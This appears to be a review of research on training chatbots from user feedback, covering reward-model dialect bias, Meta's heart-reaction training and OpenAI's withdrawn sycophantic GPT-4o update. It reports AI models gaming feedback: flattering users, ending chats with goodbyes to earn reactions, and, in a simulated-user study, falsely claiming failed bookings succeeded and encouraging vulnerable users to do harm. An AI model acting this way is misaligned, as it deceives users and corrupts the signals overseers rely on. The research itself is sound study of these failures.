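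Chatterji and colleagues report that direct user feedback also favoured requests for information or advice. This agreement is useful because the two measures cover different users: thumbs come only from people who click, while the classifier can use messages from anyone who keeps writing. But both miss people who leave without clicking or writing again, and both depend on users noticing errors. A person can see that a picture has the wrong background but may not know that a date is wrong, and this difference alone could make answers to information requests look better than images.

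The classifier has a more basic problem, which is that people do not agree on the right answers. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a blog post about the study's methods, OpenAI checked its classifiers against human judgements of 149 conversations. These came from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who received free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. The annotators' agreement on interaction quality had a kappa of only 0.13, compared with 0.46 on the topic of the conversation. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

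$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which annotators agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If chance alone would produce agreement on half the cases, a kappa of 0.13 means that the annotators agreed on about 57%.

Random disagreements largely average out over a million messages. But if the classifier labels "make the sky bluer" as dissatisfaction and "haha, thanks" as satisfaction, its results will consistently favour small talk over image editing. OpenAI has not published the classifier's instructions, so outsiders cannot check how it labels such messages. The difference between topics could therefore reflect both how people talk about them and how well ChatGPT served them.

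### Reading feedback from conversations

Researchers disagree about whether written reactions are good enough to improve a chatbot. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied conversations from WildChat and from LMSYS, which was collected on a website where people compare chatbots. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first as positive feedback, no feedback, or one of four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, correcting an error, or asking for missing information.

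By this definition, feedback is common. In the WildChat sample, 30 of 34 users gave some in their second message. Most of it was negative, whereas OpenAI's classifier found far more good interactions than bad. This may be partly because Liu and colleagues count a request to continue an answer as negative feedback, even from a user who has just called it good. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations and reached a kappa of 0.74 when sorting messages into positive, negative and neither. This is much better than the agreement in OpenAI's check, but the two had studied the same guidelines, and people can consistently apply a rule that measures satisfaction poorly.

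GPT-4o-mini was much worse at detecting feedback. It found only 36% of the feedback messages, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. The researchers had to rely on this kind of detection for their larger samples, so those results are less certain.

In the larger samples, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read some of them and found users praising the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. Prompts that led to praise were the best written on WildChat but the worst written on LMSYS, where many were attempts to get around the chatbot's safety rules. A developer who rewarded praised answers would therefore reinforce good work on WildChat but, in many cases, successful rule-breaking on LMSYS.

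Liu and colleagues concentrated on negative feedback for this reason. They took 1,000 conversations from each collection in which a user had seemed dissatisfied, and asked a stronger model to write a new answer, either with the user's feedback or from scratch. A reward model then compared the answers, sometimes with the feedback in view and sometimes without. On LMSYS, the first answer in each comparison won this often:

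| Comparison | Reward model sees the feedback | Reward model does not |
|---|---|---|
| New answer using feedback, against the original | 89% | 61% |
| New answer from scratch, against the original | 81% | 86% |
| New answer using feedback, against new answer from scratch | 48% | 19% |
| Original chatbot's next answer, against its first | 58% | 25% |

The stronger model improved on most of the original answers without user feedback. Adding feedback gave it no clear further advantage, even when the reward model had access to what the user had asked for. Training a model on the answers that used feedback helped on MTBench, a set of short, human-written questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

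Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the fault lies with the AI judges. To test this, they created answers with known flaws. They took 500 answers by OpenAI's o3 model to difficult questions and had another model damage each one in four ways: swapping cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name or reversing a piece of logic. The same model wrote the feedback a user might give. They also used 1,000 pieces of real feedback from public chat logs. In both cases, one model tried to improve the answer with and without the feedback, and an AI checker that was given the complaint judged whether each attempt had addressed it.

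A separate AI judge, which saw only the question and the two attempts, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The last column below covers only the cases in which the attempt with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not:

| Errors and model | Fixed with feedback | Fixed without feedback | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 95.6% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
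| Planted errors, smaller model | 77.9% | 42.7% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 89% | 70% | 34% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 53% | 26% | 54% |

Feedback raised the share of problems fixed in every row, most for the smaller model. Yet the judge often did not prefer the answer that contained the fix. Where it preferred that answer in 34% of cases, the other 66% includes ties as well as cases where it chose the worse answer.

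In another test, the larger model judged the smaller model's attempts. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve without feedback, and 72.2% of the time on problems it had needed feedback to solve. If this pattern is general, AI judges are least reliable on the problems where users have the most to add.

The results on real conversations are much weaker evidence than those on planted errors. Agreement between people and the AI checker (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, based on 63 cases. The last column depends on the checker's decisions, so if the checker was wrong about a third of the real cases, even a perfect judge would seem to miss about a third of the fixes. The test on real feedback also favours the attempts that used it, because the checker assesses whether an answer dealt with the user's complaint, and only one of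 the two attempts was written using that complaint. The test on planted errors avoids most of these problems, but its feedback was written by a model that had exact information about each error, and real users are often vaguer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also removed more than half of the real feedback before the test because it did not apply to everyone who might ask the same question. In their example, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it should have been vegan. The complaint is useful to that user, but a chatbot that learned from it would give vegan recipes to people who had not asked for them. This supports part of Liu and colleagues' case, since a developer who trains on unfiltered logs will include many such complaints.

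The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether feedback helps to repair a particular answer, while Liu and colleagues also tested whether training on the repaired answers makes a better chatbot. Feedback could help with the first without helping with the second. Biased judging may explain some of the earlier disappointing results, since answers written with feedback beat those written from scratch 48% of the time when the reward model could see the feedback, up from 19%, though 48% is still no better than a tie. Neither team could show the new answers to the people who had complained, who would have been better judges than any AI.

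## Audits of preference data and reward models: whose judgements the scores carry

Companies can avoid the missing ratings in chatbot logs by paying people to rate every answer, but the ratings then depend on whom they hire. If people with different backgrounds judge the same answer differently, a reward model learns the judgements of the people who were hired. Some researchers have studied this by recording who the raters are, and others by testing trained reward models.

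### Raters who judge the same answers differently

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants scored the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect". An anonymous ID links each score to a survey of the rater's age, gender, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics. The typical participant rated only 14 of the models, but which ones they missed was random.

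Models ranked differently depending on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US, Llama 7B fell seven in Asia and Mistral 7B rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be chance, since rankings also varied considerably between random samples of 100 participants. Others may reflect what people asked about. Older participants talked more about elections and travel, for example, and some models did better on controversial subjects than on everyday ones. But Kirk and colleagues found that people still preferred different answers when their questions were nearly identical, such as whether God exists.

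The researchers then simulated a developer's choice of model. They let samples of participants pick the model with the highest average score, then checked how other people had rated it. A model chosen by 100 American men tended to suit the US population less well than one chosen by a representative 100. When 100 white participants chose, the population as a whole did better but non-white participants did worse, which an overall average would hide. No model came close to satisfying everyone, and the most popular one in the US won 45% of the time against three others picked at random.

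For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, balanced by age and ethnicity as far as possible, to judge the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Every rater judged every conversation, so after the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, each conversation had 104 judgements, compared with the usual three to five.

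In one of these conversations, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. If these percentages held more widely and a company used a majority vote among five raters, an all-Black panel would label the conversation unsafe 84% of the time and an all-white panel 25% of the time. The reward model would receive only a single label, with no sign that another panel would have disagreed.

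The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone would probably produce a few gaps as large among 350 conversations. The history of lynching makes a real difference more plausible here than in most. Homan and colleagues also analysed all the ratings from a larger pool of 252 people in the US and India, using a statistical model that accounts for each person rating many conversations. They found strong effects of race and gender in combination, particularly among South Asian and East Asian women. They also report distinctive patterns among Indigenous raters, but there were only ten.

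Cleaning the data can change whose views remain. To find unreliable raters, Homan and colleagues flagged people who disagreed with others unusually often, worked suspiciously fast, or kept giving the same answer. They checked each case by hand before removing anyone. A company that automatically removed raters for frequent disagreement could lose the few members of a minority who saw a harm that others missed.

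Scores also depend on whether experts or ordinary raters give them. In the data of Aroyo and colleagues, Google's safety experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of conversations. The expert was usually stricter. In 30% of all conversations, the expert judged the conversation unsafe and the crowd judged it safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also define the guidelines for raters, so the gap may be partly because they were applying a policy while the crowd was giving its own opinion.

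### Differences within groups

Group differences can be small. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), researchers collected about 23,000 judgements of which action was preferable in everyday scenarios, with ten raters for each scenario. All the demographic groups they recorded chose actions showing a particular trait at similar rates. This offers developers some reassurance, but groups with the same average can still disagree about particular scenarios if the disagreements cancel out.

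Raters also differ in how consistent they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares the spread of each rater's judgements on a single theme with the spread that random answers would produce. Most raters were more consistent than random, but to very different degrees. They did not fall into distinct reliable and unreliable groups, so any cut-off for removing unreliable raters would be somewhat arbitrary.

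How much individual judgements vary depends on who is rating as well as on what they are rating. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), two groups rated the same 2,345 artworks. Allowing for personal taste improved predictions only about a quarter as much for 129 students in Japan and China as for the other group, and the student group's smaller size did not explain the difference. Rating art is very different from rating chatbot answers, but the result is a reason not to treat high agreement on one panel as proof that a question has a single right answer.

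### How a paired audit works

Most public preference data come without details of the raters, so researchers often test the reward model instead. In a paired audit, they write the same content in two forms, such as two dialects, and have the reward model score both. For pair $i$ the gap is

$$d_i = s(\text{form A}_i) - s(\text{form B}_i).$$

If form makes no difference, the average gap should be zero. The usual test divides the average by its standard error:

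$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{sd}(d)/\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $\text{sd}(d)$ is the standard deviation of the gaps. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is unlikely to be chance. Pairing makes the test sensitive, because scores vary greatly from one question to the next and the subtraction removes that variation.

The drawback of sensitivity is that trivial gaps become statistically significant in a large sample. With 1,200 pairs, an average gap of 6% of a standard deviation is enough. Raw gaps are also hard to compare because every reward model has its own scale (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026, *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*). Researchers therefore divide the average gap by a standard deviation to get an effect size, or count how often each form scores higher.

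### *Rejected Dialects*

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, used such pairs to look for bias against African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a standard benchmark whose items each have a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. They used rules to convert all three texts into African American Language, first changing the grammar (for example, dropping "is") and then respelling words to reflect pronunciation. They also scored 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly tweets and their standard English equivalents.

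| Comparison | Result for the 17 reward models |
|---|---|
| How often the better answer scored higher, in each dialect | Less often in African American Language for all 17, by 4 percentage points on average (significant for 12) |
| The same answer in each dialect | Standard English scored higher in all 17 |
| Replies in each dialect to a prompt in African American Language | Standard English scored higher in all 17 |
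| Texts written by people, without a prompt | Standard English scored higher in 6, African American Language in 9, no clear difference in 2 |

The drop in accuracy amounts to about 70 extra mistakes per model, and some of them matter. For one prompt, a request for a partner's iPhone PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in standard English, but scored "1234" higher after the conversion.

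The conversion is the study's weak point. In earlier tests, speakers of the dialect rated text respelled by these rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, and one converted answer contains "lift eat otha up" for "lift each other up". A dialect classifier gave the better answers an average score for African American Language of 0.06 before conversion and 0.10 after, far below the 0.39 it gave to texts by people. Some of the penalty may therefore be for strange spelling. The mixed results on real texts fit that explanation but don't settle it, because those texts have no prompts and look little like chatbot answers.

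It is also unclear whether a chatbot should reply in the user's dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less desirable than one that used standard English, including on trustworthiness. If most speakers share that preference, a lower score for replies in the dialect partly reflects what users want, which the score is meant to measure. This would not justify lower accuracy, because a user who writes in dialect still wants the better answer.

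### *The Dialect Tax*

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and African American Language. The same correct answer followed both versions, so only the dialect of the question changed.

Eight of the ten models had a statistically significant gap. Five gave higher scores when the question was in standard English and three when it was in African American Language. The direction also depended on the task. Averaged across all ten models, scores were 0.43 points higher for standard English on programming problems, but higher for African American Language by 0.08 on logic and 0.14 on planning. There was no clear gap in mathematics. These effects were all small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation, and the averages give more weight to models with wider scales.

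Yang then looked for the source of the gaps in individual words. The study compared words and word fragments that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", with others that occurred only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Each was scored as the whole answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The dialect items scored higher by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, so a simple penalty on dialect vocabulary cannot explain the lower scores on full problems. However, the two sets were not paired by meaning, and a word like "regardless" is an odd answer to that question in any dialect.

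### How both results can hold

The two studies seem to disagree about whether reward models penalise African American Language, but they changed different parts of the conversation. Suppose a reward model takes off one point when the answer is in dialect and adds 0.2 when the question is:

| Question | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 3.0 |
| Dialect | Standard | 3.2 |
| Standard | Dialect | 2.0 |
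| Dialect | Dialect | 2.2 |

In an invented example, a researcher who changes only the question into dialect sees the score rise from 3.0 to 3.2, a small preference for dialect. If only the answer is changed, the score falls from 3.2 to 2.2, or from 3.0 to 2.0, which is a large penalty. This pattern fits the published results. In Mire and colleagues' audit, the penalties for answers converted into dialect were between 0.4 and 1.0 standard deviations, several times larger than the typical effect of the question's dialect. The studies also used different reward models and kinds of text, which could explain some of the difference in their results.

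The two kinds of gap affect training differently because a chatbot chooses its answer but not the user's question. If answers in standard English score higher, training pushes the chatbot towards standard English. If a question's dialect shifts the scores of all possible answers by the same amount, the chatbot learns much the same behaviour as it would without the gap, just as it does when the complaint ratio $k$ is constant.

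The question's dialect would do harm if it changed which answer the reward model scored highest. Neither study isolates this effect. Yang scored only the correct answer to each problem, and the accuracy test in *Rejected Dialects* changed the dialect of the answers along with that of the questions. Researchers could easily test this by converting the prompts in RewardBench to another dialect and leaving both answers in standard English.

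Biases can change direction in areas other than dialect too. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 reward models for stereotypes, using pairs of sentences in which one fitted a stereotype and the other went against it. Leading models tended to score the sentence that went against the stereotype higher when the subject was race or religion, and the sentence that fitted it higher when the subject was gender or occupation. An audit that reports only the average can miss such biases. For example, if a model prefers the sentence that goes against the stereotype in 60% of pairs about race and 40% of pairs about occupation, and there are equally many of each, its average is a neutral 50%.

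The same paper shows how much the wording of a test can affect its result. One reward model scored the morally acceptable of two actions higher in only 39% of pairs, but in over 99% after the researchers reworded the prompt. A developer who had seen only the first result would have misjudged what the model had learned.

### Comparing scores with public opinion

Paired audits need two texts that mean the same thing. For political and moral questions, researchers can instead compare a reward model's scores with survey answers. In an earlier study, Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had them score every possible reply. The study then turned the scores $s_c$ for each question into shares that add up to 100%:

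$$\text{share of answer } c = \frac{e^{s_c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

If 60% of a group agree with a statement and the reward model also gives "agree" a 60% share, the two match. Each of 60 demographic groups gets an alignment score between 0 and 1, which is its average match over all questions.

The reward models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. This agreement was very high for income groups (0.91) and close to zero for citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and poorly matched some religious groups and people with more extreme political views. Telling a reward model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly helped, and more often than not made the match worse.

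These rankings may partly reflect the formula that converts scores into shares. If a model scores two answers 0.2 points apart, their shares are 55% and 45%. If another model puts them in the same order but uses a scale ten times as wide, the shares are 88% and 12%. A reward model with a narrow scale will therefore seem closest to groups whose members are evenly divided, and far from groups whose members mostly agree. That could explain some of the low scores for people with extreme views. A researcher could check this by rescaling each model's scores and seeing whether the ranking of groups changes.

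Even a sound ranking would not be evidence of who supplied the training labels. A reward model's scores can match the opinions of Southerners even if none of its raters were Southern, because the raters' opinions on other matters, or the text used to pretrain the model, could produce the same scores. Most of the data also date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current models.

### Why a gap does not reveal its cause

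A reward model might score dialect lower for at least four reasons. The company may have hired few people who speak it, raters may have marked it down out of prejudice, the underlying language model may have absorbed a bias before it saw any ratings, or the preference data may contain too few examples. Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would help to isolate it |
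|---|---|
| Who was hired | People outside the panel rate the same answers |
| Rater prejudice | The original raters judge pairs that differ only in dialect |
| Pretraining | Developers train reward models on the same ratings but from different starting models |
| Too few examples | Developers add reliable ratings of dialect texts and retrain |

There are hints about the last two in the published audits. The research institute Ai2 built two of the reward models in *The Dialect Tax* on versions of Llama 8B. The one built from the base model scored questions in standard English 0.41 points higher on average, while the one built from a version trained to follow instructions scored them 0.19 lower. Unless their preference data also differed, the starting model must account for the reversal. Yang also found that nine base models were worse at predicting text in African American Language than in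 standard English. On average, they gave each next word or fragment a little over half the probability they gave in standard English.

Mire and colleagues ran their dialect classifier on the public datasets behind most of the reward models they tested. The average score for African American Language was between 0.05 and 0.08, so the training data contains little of it. They did not retrain any model with more, so the shortage is a plausible but undemonstrated cause of the models' results.

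The first two causes are harder to study because doing so requires information about the raters. Kirk and colleagues note that most preference datasets give few details about who took part. Tracing a score back to individual labels would not help much if nobody knows who gave them. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for raters' demographics, which would at least let outsiders see who was missing from a panel. But a summary of the whole dataset cannot link a judgement to a kind of rater. That requires an anonymous rater ID and a profile for each rating, as in PRISM and DICES. Separating prejudice from real differences in quality would also require the same raters to judge matched pairs.

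Auditors also have limited access to reward models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) observed that developers had rarely released these models or evaluated them rigorously. Researchers can now download dozens, but a company's own reward model may be trained on judgements from different raters who followed different instructions. Outsiders cannot run even the simplest paired audit on that model without the company's help.

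## What happened when models were trained on user reactions

An audit can show which answers a reward model scores highly, but not how a chatbot will behave after training on those scores. Meta and OpenAI have trained chatbots on users' reactions and described some of the results, and other researchers have run similar training with simulated users.

### Meta's Love reactions

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to react to it with an emoji. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot to earn more heart emojis, which Meta calls Love reactions. Users gave hearts to about 0.1% of answers. The hearts clustered in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat on a friendly note.

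The researchers trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the chance that an answer would get a heart. They labelled answers with a heart 1 and all others 0. Because hearts are rare, they oversampled answers with hearts until these made up 10% of the examples. The other 900,000 would have included good answers as well as bad ones, all labelled 0, so maximising clicks on the heart can favour a worse answer.

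The reward model gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom react warmly to refusals, even justified ones. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the data barely helped, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the problem. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

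They also checked whether a reward model can learn from single reactions instead of pairs. They took an existing set of paired comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. Accuracy fell by only 3%, which suggests that the lack of pairs does little harm. The test didn't measure the effect of users not reacting, because every answer had a label.

### Three versions in a live test

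Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the same weights to helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) in each but a different weight to the predicted chance of a heart. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, a method known as an A/B test, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The live test supplied the heart counts, while the helpfulness and safety results come from separate tests on fixed sets of prompts:

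| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million answers | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| False refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users, rather than individual prompts, to the groups being compared, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

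Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the middle version and 16% for the most heavily trained one, but percentages of a reward score mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would choose the untrained version's answer about 56% of the time in a typical pair. That is a small loss, but it does not fit their statement that the chatbot gained up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety.

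The most visible change was in tone. Answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual chat. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to end conversations. The most heavily trained version overused phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and in one conversation repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart because people gave hearts as they were leaving, and the chatbot learned to act as if users were about to go.

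The goodbyes account for little of the increase directly. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the usual rate, they would add only about 2% to the total. But ending conversations early could also inflate the result, because Meta counted hearts per answer. Suppose one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart and each has ten answers, a rate of 0.1%. If the chatbot ends each conversation after eight answers instead, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% increase with the same number of hearts. Counting hearts per user would show whether this happened.

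### Why predicting hearts does not validate them

Before this training, the researchers had tested the reward model on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them optimised for hearts. For each version, they compared the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in hearts when Meta tried that version on users. The correlation was 0.95. They proposed using the score, alongside other checks, to stop releases that would reduce hearts, and concluded that hearts are "a solid proxy for user satisfaction".

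The correlation supports the proposal but not the conclusion, because it compares predicted hearts with actual hearts, and both concern the proxy $Y$ rather than the target $Y^*$. If people gave hearts only to cheerful goodbyes, a reward model that had learned this habit would predict hearts just as well.

In the live test, the predicted chance of a heart was 18% higher than the baseline for the middle version and 33% higher for the most heavily trained one. Actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions were right about the direction of the change, but the most heavily trained version had also begun saying goodbye to people who had not finished. A developer who looked only at predicted and actual hearts would have chosen that version.

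Han and colleagues had some evidence linking hearts to user retention. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in their second week. For thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down, 7% lower. However, people who like the chatbot may both click more hearts and come back more often, even if their hearts don't indicate which answers were good.

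The link is also tiny at the scale of the experiment. The most heavily trained version raised the share of answers with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the relationship were causal and the researchers had measured hearts as a share of each user's answers, that increase would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. Returning to a chatbot is also a proxy, since people can return to one that is bad for them, just as they approved of disempowering conversations with Claude.

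### Meta's second attempt

A later Meta project was more cautious about using reactions. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their stated goal was engagement, and their main reward came from annotators' choices between answers. They also trained models to predict reactions such as a thumbs-up or whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, but judged these unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

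- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the reward favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses, such as romantic role play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.
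- The models paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The differences between uses may partly reflect real differences in quality, but they affect a reward model the same way as a complaint ratio $k$ that varies by topic. Nie and colleagues kept the predicted reactions only as an extra score for ranking the candidate answers that the next version would learn from.

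Annotators' choices did not prevent over-optimisation either. The reward model rated version 12 above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, far more than usual, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. When Meta released version 12 to some users, one measure of active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%. The live test also measured engagement, so it could show when a character failed to engage users but not when it engaged them too much.

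Nie and colleagues also found that a behaviour can become more common during training without being rewarded. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from the reward model's input, yet the average number of emojis rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Developers therefore cannot assume that a newly added reward caused a behaviour that appears during training.

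### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced that question of cause when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. That night, to limit the effects, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

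Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

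The A/B test was a weak check on this update, because OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the reward and also looks at them in A/B tests. If users give a thumbs-up too readily to answers that agree with them, training on these ratings produces more of those answers, which then look like an improvement in the A/B test, however many users it includes.

Other measures of popularity could have failed in the same way. The Decoder, summarising *New York Times* reporting, describes a version of the model known internally as "HH" that did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic.

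### How much the thumbs were to blame

OpenAI's update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others, so this case does not prove that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by itself makes a chatbot sycophantic. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of users sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

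Changes that are harmless on their own can cause a problem together. In a hypothetical example, the primary reward puts a frank answer 0.5 points ahead of a flattering one. Adding the thumbs reward reduces that lead by 0.3 points, and another change also reduces it by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.2 points ahead, but together they put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1. Testing each change separately would have found no problem, and removing either one would have fixed the combined version, so there is no single correct figure for how much of the problem the thumbs reward caused.

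OpenAI could have learned more about the effect of the thumbs reward by comparing the full update with two other versions, one trained with everything except that reward and one with that reward as the only change. Its accounts include no such comparison. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and said the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models. The fuller account, published on 2 May, presented the thumbs reward as an addition. Both can be true if the company had previously used the ratings in another way.

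*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI traced its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for a nerdy style. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the creatures, and found that the reward scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI then removed the reward and filtered the training data.

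This was in effect a paired audit of a reward signal. The same approach could test a reward based on thumbs ratings, using pairs of frank and flattering answers, although flattery is harder to detect than the word "goblin". The case also showed that a reward can affect answers outside the setting where developers apply it. The reward for the nerdy personality applied only to answers in that personality, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in other answers. A warm style that earns heart reactions in companionship chats could spread to medical advice in the same way.

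### What OpenAI has changed since

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also made avoiding sycophancy part of the reward for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

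These comparisons are with the GPT-4o model in use at the time, not with the withdrawn update, so the improvement goes beyond undoing that update's mistake. The score is weaker evidence than the live results, because OpenAI had rewarded the model for scoring well on sycophancy, and a model can learn to satisfy a particular measure. The live results came from real conversations but were preliminary.

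OpenAI kept learning from user behaviour. GPT-5 used a router to choose which model answered each message, and the company continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. In a later post, OpenAI wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It is still unclear from its disclosures about its 2026 models whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are part of the reward.

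OpenAI also uses reactions to find misbehaviour, without using them as a reward signal. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the company has AI models look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour in these conversations as in others. In one, it kept insisting on the wrong location for an earthquake that the user had just felt. In another, it promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours.

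Using reactions this way is safer than using them as a reward, because a misleading reaction wastes some of an investigator's time but does not train the chatbot. But the search starts with users who become unhappy, so it is poorly suited to finding sycophancy, which often pleases people. An investigator would also need to examine a random sample of conversations with contented users.

### Training on simulated users

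Before these incidents, researchers had used simulations to study what might happen if developers trained on reactions from people who are easily influenced. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, note that an equivalent experiment on real users would be expensive and could be unethical. They repeated the following steps:

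1. The chatbot, a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training, replied to some of 128,000 invented situations.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the conversation.
3. Training made the chatbot more likely to give answers like the best-rated ones and less likely to give answers like the worst-rated ones.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds of training. It encouraged users to take drugs or steal if they wanted to, and agreed with extreme political views. In a booking task where the booking tool always failed, users tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim the booking had succeeded, which users could not check.

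Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only some users approve of harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the descriptions of the other users presented them as independent. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to give them harmful encouragement and to give almost everyone else appropriate advice.

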